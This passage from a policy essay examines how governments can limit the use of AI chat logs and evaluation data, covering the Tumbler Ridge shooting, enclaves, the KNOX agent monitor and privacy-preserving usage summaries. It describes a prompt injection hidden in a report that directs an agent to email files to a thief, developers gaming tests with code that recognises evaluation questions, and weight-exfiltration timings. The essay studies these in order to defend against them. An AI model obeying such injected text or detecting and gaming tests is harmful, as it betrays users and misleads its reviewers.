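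| Training records suggest fraud | Prosecutors, regulators, cheated customers, competitors | Money, and business that honest competitors should have won | Developers keep vaguer records or hide them from reviewers |

#### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose posts included scenarios of gun violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police. The company decided against it because it saw no credible or imminent planning, according to the Canadian news site paNOW.

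On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people: the shooter's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator (Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*). OpenAI contacted the police only afterwards. It also discovered that Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban with a second account (CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)).

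Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had recently changed its rules and would now report such exchanges. It also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, an internet-law clinic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an article alleging that ChatGPT gave a vivid account of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, a safety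 agency would have wanted the chats even if only to study the chatbot.

No purpose limit stopped OpenAI from calling the police, so the case is mainly evidence about where to set the threshold for reporting. Requiring an "imminent" threat was a poor test, since the attack came more than seven months after the ban. But a lower threshold brings many false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in 100,000 conversations in a weekly log of 100 million, police would receive 1,000 false reports.

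*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a legal duty to report would make this worse, because companies see only fragments of language and would over-report to be safe. It adds that police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the home. That fact could support either side, since a report might have told police little or might have given them the information they lacked. The second possibility is also the argument for banks' suspicious activity reports.

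Canada's proposed response is Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would make companies report their criteria and processes for notifying the police about dangerous users (JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026)). British Columbia wanted the bill to do more (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). A law professor told CKOM that a legal threshold for notifying the police probably wouldn't differ greatly from the company's own, so setting one might not change much.

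A critic writing in the Epoch Times (*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*) expects companies to monitor users more and tell police more, because the duties are unclear and the penalties reach 3% of worldwide revenue. This is the reverse of the problem with the wall, since companies would be penalized mostly for not reporting.

A safety agency whose logs don't name users could ask the developer to identify the user and assess the danger. After Tumbler Ridge, it would be unwise to let the developer alone decide whether to alert the police, so the agency should also be able to alert them itself.

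#### A software flaw

The United States has a written procedure for software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in 2017, a federal agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a board of representatives from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The NSA runs the secretariat.

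Members normally have five business days to respond. The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it is for spying or police work, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

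Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only in early 2017, when it feared that someone had stolen its hacking tool. Hackers published the tool that April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Many of the affected computers didn't have Microsoft's patch installed. The US government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it didn't report how many it kept secret.

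Suppose the Commerce Department's testing centre is measuring a model's hacking ability, and the model finds a flaw in a popular router. If the centre submits the flaw to the board to get it repaired, the NSA and the CIA will learn of it before the router's maker does. Under the 2017 rules, agreements with private partners can also restrict what the government discloses, so a badly drafted confidentiality clause could keep the flaw from the router's maker.

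The testing agreement could instead require the centre to tell the maker promptly unless the board gives written reasons for delay. The maker needs to know about the flaw, but not which model found it or how the developer trained that model. Disclosure also makes more sense as AI improves, because a flaw that one model finds today may be easy for a criminal's model to find in six months.

#### Training records that suggest fraud

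Suppose a developer assured hospitals that it never trained on their patients' messages, but its training log lists those messages as a dataset. Prosecutors, the hospitals, and competitors would all want to know, and competitors might also learn what else is in the dataset list.

Fraud is the weakest case for an emergency exception. The harm is serious, but a few weeks' delay seldom leads to a death, and prosecutors can demand records under their own powers once they have grounds. Federal ethics rules tell employees to report fraud to the appropriate authorities, so a purpose limit should specify whether that duty still applies. Even if a reviewer passed on a tip without the log itself, that would be derivative use of the log, and it could still make developers wary of showing reviewers anything. Requiring a judge's approval for such a tip would be a reasonable compromise.

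Some fraud falls within the safety purpose. If a developer trained its model on the answers to a biological-weapons test and then reported the score as genuine, the agency could act on that without needing an exception to the purpose limit.

### Designing a narrow exception

Opponents argue that exceptions grow. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 letters that cited emergencies to get call records without legal process, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found that many involved no emergency. Supporters reply that when a life is at stake, officials will ignore a rule that has no exceptions, and will act without records or limits. In Singapore, for example, ministers promised that contact-tracing data would be used only for contact tracing, but police used it in a murder case. Both concerns are valid, so each part of an exception should address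 both.

The first part is a threshold of harm, such as a specific and credible threat of death, serious injury or major damage to essential services. A threshold of "public safety" would be too easy to stretch. The visa search should not meet the threshold, however urgently the immigration agency asks. The threshold shouldn't require an attack to be imminent, because that would exclude a case like Tumbler Ridge.

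Someone outside the agency that wants the information should approve the transfer. An outsider has less reason to approve weak requests, though the wall's gatekeepers show that an outsider can also be too strict. In an emergency, the reviewer should be able to call the police first and seek approval within a day or two. American intelligence law similarly lets the attorney general authorise emergency surveillance before a court approves it, but requires an application within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected.

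The reviewer should pass on only the finding, not the whole dataset. Police would get the one threatening conversation, which is quicker to send than a week of logs and gives them nothing else to search. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* describes a similar method used at "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations, where a screener read the raw intercepts and chose what to pass to criminal investigators. A screener can miss a detail that a detective would recognise, so police should be able to ask follow-up questions.

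A written record lets people see whether the exception is growing, especially if an inspector publishes how often the agency uses it and how many alarms were false. The reviewer can write the record after the phone call. The 1995 procedures required a log of the FBI's contacts with prosecutors, but a safety agency should also record serious cases it decided not to share. Inspectors could then criticise the agency for sharing too little as well as too much.

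Later notice lets the user and the developer challenge a bad decision. Telling a suspect immediately could be dangerous, so the agency needs to be able to delay notice. But officials may want to delay it forever, so a judge should have to approve each extension. Under the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, people generally learn of the surveillance only if the government uses the results against them in a proceeding, so those it wrongly suspected may never find out.

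Finally, the police should be allowed to use the conversation only to prevent or prosecute the threatened attack, and should have to delete it when they no longer need it for that. Without this limit, an officer checking whether a user was about to attack a school might notice that the user's visa had expired and tell the immigration agency. The limit wouldn't slow the police in stopping an attack, because it restricts only what officials do with the conversation afterwards.

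## Can technical design enforce a purpose limit?

A law can require police to use a chat that threatens an attack only to prevent that attack, but it depends on officers obeying. Software can block some forbidden uses. The FBI's system, for example, stopped running searches whose only stated purpose was to find evidence of a crime. Several designs could place similar limits on safety reviews, but they mostly control what leaves a protected environment and are weaker at controlling what a reviewer does inside it.

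### Inspection without copies

The simplest design keeps the material on the developer's premises. The developer puts the week of chat logs on a computer with no internet connection and no way to attach a drive. The reviewer signs in, runs searches and takes notes, and someone checks the notes before the reviewer leaves. SIFMA also suggests screen-sharing for banks.

This stops the immigration agency from getting the logs in bulk, but a reviewer could still search for expired visas and remember ten names.

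### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs code its operator can't read or alter. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a reviewer can use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
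2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of software it trusts. If they match, the developer sends its weights and the reviewer sends its test questions.
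5. Both sides approve the test code. The enclave runs it and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

The approval step can impose a purpose limit. If the approved code uses fixed questions about pathogens and releases only a score, the reviewer can't use the session to write a hacking tool. Either side can hide parts of its code from the other if software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

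Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the material, run the test and return the results.

The 2026 trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used real secrets. Singapore's institute used private questions designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran a separate test with questions that no model had processed before. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google couldn't replace all its proprietary code in time, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it couldn't inspect everything. They also acknowledge that the setup relied on Google's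 own services to sign and verify the attestation, so the company under test helped vouch for the test environment.

A bigger problem for purpose limitation is that AVERI's staff received the model's full answers to grade them, so the enclave did little to limit what they could use the model for. The enclave could grade the answers itself and release only scores, but then reviewers couldn't read the answers to spot dangers the grader missed.

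### KNOX

A fixed list of questions is fairly easy to approve in advance, but an AI agent's actions are harder to approve because it chooses each step as it goes. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) proposes a system for testing agents in the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems before release.

KNOX runs three components inside an Intel processor's enclave. The planner, a language model, turns the user's request into a list of expected actions. The executor, another language model, carries them out. The reference monitor checks each action before it happens. The models' heavy computation runs on an Nvidia H100 chip with similar protection.

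Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a sales report and email the summary to an auditor. Before the executor opens the report, the planner writes a policy manifest that specifies:

- the expected actions, in order, including the auditor's address
- the files and operating-system functions that those actions need
- the laws that apply, which in the tests were the GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA
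- when to stop, for example after a set number of attempts.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to email the file to a thief, the executor may try to send the email. The monitor compares the hash of the proposed email with the hash of the expected one and blocks it because they differ. For legal questions, the monitor relies on another language model as a judge, which considers who is sending what information about whom, to whom, and on what terms.

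#### What the record contains and who can check it

The attested execution graph records each proposed action, the checks on it, and the result or the reason for blocking it. Each entry's fingerprint feeds into the next:

*cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)*

Here *mᵢ* is the hash of entry *i*, *seqᵢ* is its position, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces. If someone alters the fifth entry, every later value changes, including the last. The enclave's hardware signs the last value together with a fingerprint of the graph's shape, which shows whether anyone has removed a second agent's whole branch of work.

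Regulators receive this graph and the signature, but not the weights. They can check that a genuine chip produced the record, that nobody has changed or removed an entry, and that each action the monitor allowed matches the manifest. They can also check that the models that ran have the claimed fingerprints. Several regulators can each run these checks without trusting one another. They still need a reliable way to learn the fingerprint of the model the company sells.

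#### Results and limits

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 cases with simulated services and three small open models as executors. The monitor blocked every unplanned action the executors proposed and allowed every planned one. The legal judge caught all the violations by two of the executors but only 82% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked 4–10% of lawful actions.

Running all the checks together added at most 0.42% to the computing time, and each individual check added less than 1%. These figures exclude the overhead of using an enclave, which was under 7% in earlier studies.

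KNOX is designed to withstand malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and a server whose operator can't be trusted. It assumes that the planner and executor are standard models from trusted public sources. It doesn't cover attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, and it doesn't eliminate side channels, which are clues such as timing that can reveal what a protected program is doing. Leaving out physical attacks is a serious omission for a machine that sits in a developer's or an agency's building. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from enclaves by inserting hardware between the processor and its memory, and Duddu and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on manufacturers fixing this.

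Another problem is that KNOX checks whether the agent keeps to the user's request, but not whether the request serves a permitted purpose. If a reviewer asked an agent to list everyone in the logs with an expired visa, the planner would write a manifest that allowed the search. The sandbox could have a judge compare each request with a list of permitted studies, but an official could describe the visa search as research into travel questions. A judge that missed 18% of one model's violations would be a weak defence against someone trying to fool it.

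### How much can leak through a narrow channel?

An enclave keeps weights secret only if they can't leave through its output. A model with one trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by a channel's capacity in bits per second gives the time needed to copy the model.

| Output channel | Capacity | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fast data-centre link | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
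| Office connection | 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| Slow connection | 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| Text only | 10 kilobits per second | 51 years |
| Daily reports | 1 megabyte per day | About 5,500 years |

A thief could cut these times by three-quarters by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, though the model would lose some quality. Using fifty accounts, each sending 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy the full sixteen-bit version in less than four days, so the cap has to cover all the accounts together.

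Even the slowest channel in the table lets findings out. A page of text takes about 3,000 bytes, so 1 megabyte a day holds more than 300 pages. That could include instructions for attacking a router, and a user's name and address would fit on one line. A tighter cap couldn't block a developer's secrets while letting safety findings through, because "the model explains how to grow this pathogen" is about as long as a description of the developer's best training trick. A cap can prevent the theft of a model, but someone still has to check what the reports contain.

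### Private summaries of usage data

A safety agency may be able to learn how often people ask about pathogens without reading any chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic summarises conversations. One model reads each chat and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and analysts see only the results left after a final check removes summaries that contain private information.

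In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, it produced no groups with private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, summarising 100 million would cost about $49,000.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions, and each team received summaries of about 250,000 conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions before running them on users' chats. That review served as a purpose check, and a question about expired visas would have stood out. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results,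 and couldn't.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) are less confident. In *CLIOPATRA*, they planted chats designed to defeat the protections in their own copy of the system, and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because an outsider wouldn't know when chats were being collected for a study or what the study's questions were. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the people running the study or their acquaintances might know. A government agency that wrote the questions would know, and it might already have information about the people it was looking for.

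Summaries also hide things that a safety reviewer should see. A summary would leave out the user who named a school, a day and a gun, because one person is too small a group to report. Badly worded questions can also produce misleading groups, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats.

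#### Finding one person by subtraction

A minimum group size doesn't always protect individuals. Suppose the agency may request any total that covers at least 50 users. It asks how many of a town's 60 users mentioned an expired visa, and the answer is 8. It then asks the same question about the 59 users who joined before March, knowing that only one person joined later, and the answer is 7. The rules permit both totals, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the newest user mentioned an expired visa.

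In a similar example from Anthropic, a group of 100 conversations contains 70 with low frustration and 29 with medium, so the remaining one must be high. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

Random noise makes subtraction less useful. Differential privacy adds enough noise that one person's data barely affects the likely answer. The strength of the protection is set by a number called epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, including or excluding one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 2.7, and the standard method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The difference between the agency's two totals would have a standard deviation of 2, so a true difference of 1 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

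The agency could ask both questions 100 times and average the answers. With fresh noise each time, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.2, which would reveal the newest user's secret again. The system therefore needs to limit the total epsilon across all the answers. If it divides a total epsilon of 1 among the 200 answers, each one has noise with a standard deviation of about 280. That much noise makes the figures for a town of 60 useless but hardly affects a count of half a million.

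A simpler protection is to refuse to give a total if the group it covers differs from an earlier group by fewer than 50 people, or to fix the list of questions in advance. If a limit applied to each reviewer separately, two reviewers could get round it by comparing their answers.

Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply to Clio's detailed text summaries. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Google system that applies differential privacy throughout, from grouping the chats to choosing the keywords for each summary. Google has used it to study requests for AI-generated images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes the guarantee as making it "impossible" to reveal sensitive data. That is too strong, because differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal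 about one person but doesn't eliminate it. Differential privacy also does little to protect large groups, such as the neighbourhoods in the wartime census figures.

### Tamper-evident records and deletion

A chain of fingerprints like the one in KNOX can also record every query a reviewer makes. Each entry could contain the time, the reviewer's account, the query and the stated reason. A third party would keep a copy of the log, or at least the latest fingerprint. If the agency later removed the visa search from its own copy, the fingerprints would no longer match.

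This arrangement would leave a record even where the European Commission had ordered a developer to disable its own logging. The third party could encrypt the queries and open them only for an audit, or it could let cleared overseers read them immediately and block improper ones, as in the US Treasury's payment-tracking programme. But the chain shows only whether someone has changed the log, not whether a stated reason is true or whether a query bypassed the logger. The log also needs its own purpose limit, since it may name the people reviewers searched for.

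Deletion is easiest inside an enclave. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key to its encrypted memory, so anything left there becomes unreadable. Outside an enclave, an agency can show that it wiped a particular disk, but it can't prove that nobody made another copy.

Tools trained on the logs are easy to overlook. An agency might delete the week of chats but keep a classifier trained on them to find requests about pathogens. The classifier could retain traces of the chats, and staff could adapt it to find questions about visas. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework called AuditableLLM, which records every update to a language model in a tamper-evident log. If a safety agency also recorded which chats it used for each update, an inspector could find the tools it had to delete. Such deletion has a precedent in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required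 Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

Deleting a tool can also destroy useful safety work. Where possible, the agency should train the classifier on invented chats from the start, so that it can keep the classifier after deleting the real chats.

### Who should hold the keys?

Encryption can enforce a purpose limit by restricting which programs receive the decryption key. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which a user's device encrypts its data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key-management service inside an enclave releases the key only to those steps. For a safety review, such a service could unlock the chats for a program that counted requests about pathogens and refuse a program that listed people with expired visas.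 Scale is still a problem. According to slides published by USENIX (2026), Google's system ran on ordinary processors with a small language model and handled up to about 100,000 inputs at a time.

Whoever can change the list of permitted programs controls the limit. If the agency can change it, a new minister can add the visa search, but if only the developer can, it can refuse a test that might embarrass it. The developer, the agency and an independent body, such as a data protection authority, could each hold part of the approval key, so that any two of them could approve a program. The agency and the independent body could then overrule a stalling developer. But the agency and the developer could also approve a search of users' chats without the independent body, so any program that uses usage data should require that body's approval.

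A divided key still requires trust in the companies that make and run the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude. That assumption is reasonable when the threat is a business rival, but less so when it is a government that might pressure both. Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are all American, which should worry a European agency more than an American one.

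### Can the developer bias the review?

A developer that runs the test environment could load a better-behaved version of the model or supply code that recognises test questions. In the double-blind design, whichever side hosts the enclave can also switch it off, perhaps when the results start to look bad.

Summaries give the developer further influence over what the recipient sees. In its research pilot, Anthropic removed or redacted about 2–3% of the groups in each study and gave the researchers brief reasons. It says it redacted descriptions of misuse only when they showed how users had got round its safeguards. That was sensible for data it was about to publish, but a safety agency would want to see those groups.

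Some of this bias can be checked. A developer could be required to publish the fingerprint of each model it releases, so that reviewers could confirm they had tested the released version. An agency could test a summary system by planting a known number of fake chats about pathogens and checking whether the totals include them. It could also run the enclave in a data centre that neither side controls.

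These checks don't fully replace reading the raw material. METR and Redwood's investigators noticed gaps in OpenAI's first batch of transcripts, which would have been much harder to spot from totals. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access makes government testers more effective. Reviewers might sensibly start with scores and summaries, then open a small sample of chats if something looks wrong and the independent body approves.

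### What no design can do

Software can check a reviewer's request, but it can't detect the reviewer's intention or erase what the reviewer has learned. For example, destroying the encryption keys makes the logged chats unreadable, but a reviewer may still remember an address from one of them.

A government can also force changes to the safeguards. It could order the developer and the independent body to approve new software that permits the visa search, or pass a law that abolishes the independent body. Attestation makes such a change harder to hide, because the new software has a different fingerprint and anyone who can check the attestation will notice. But if the order also forbids disclosure, users may never find out.
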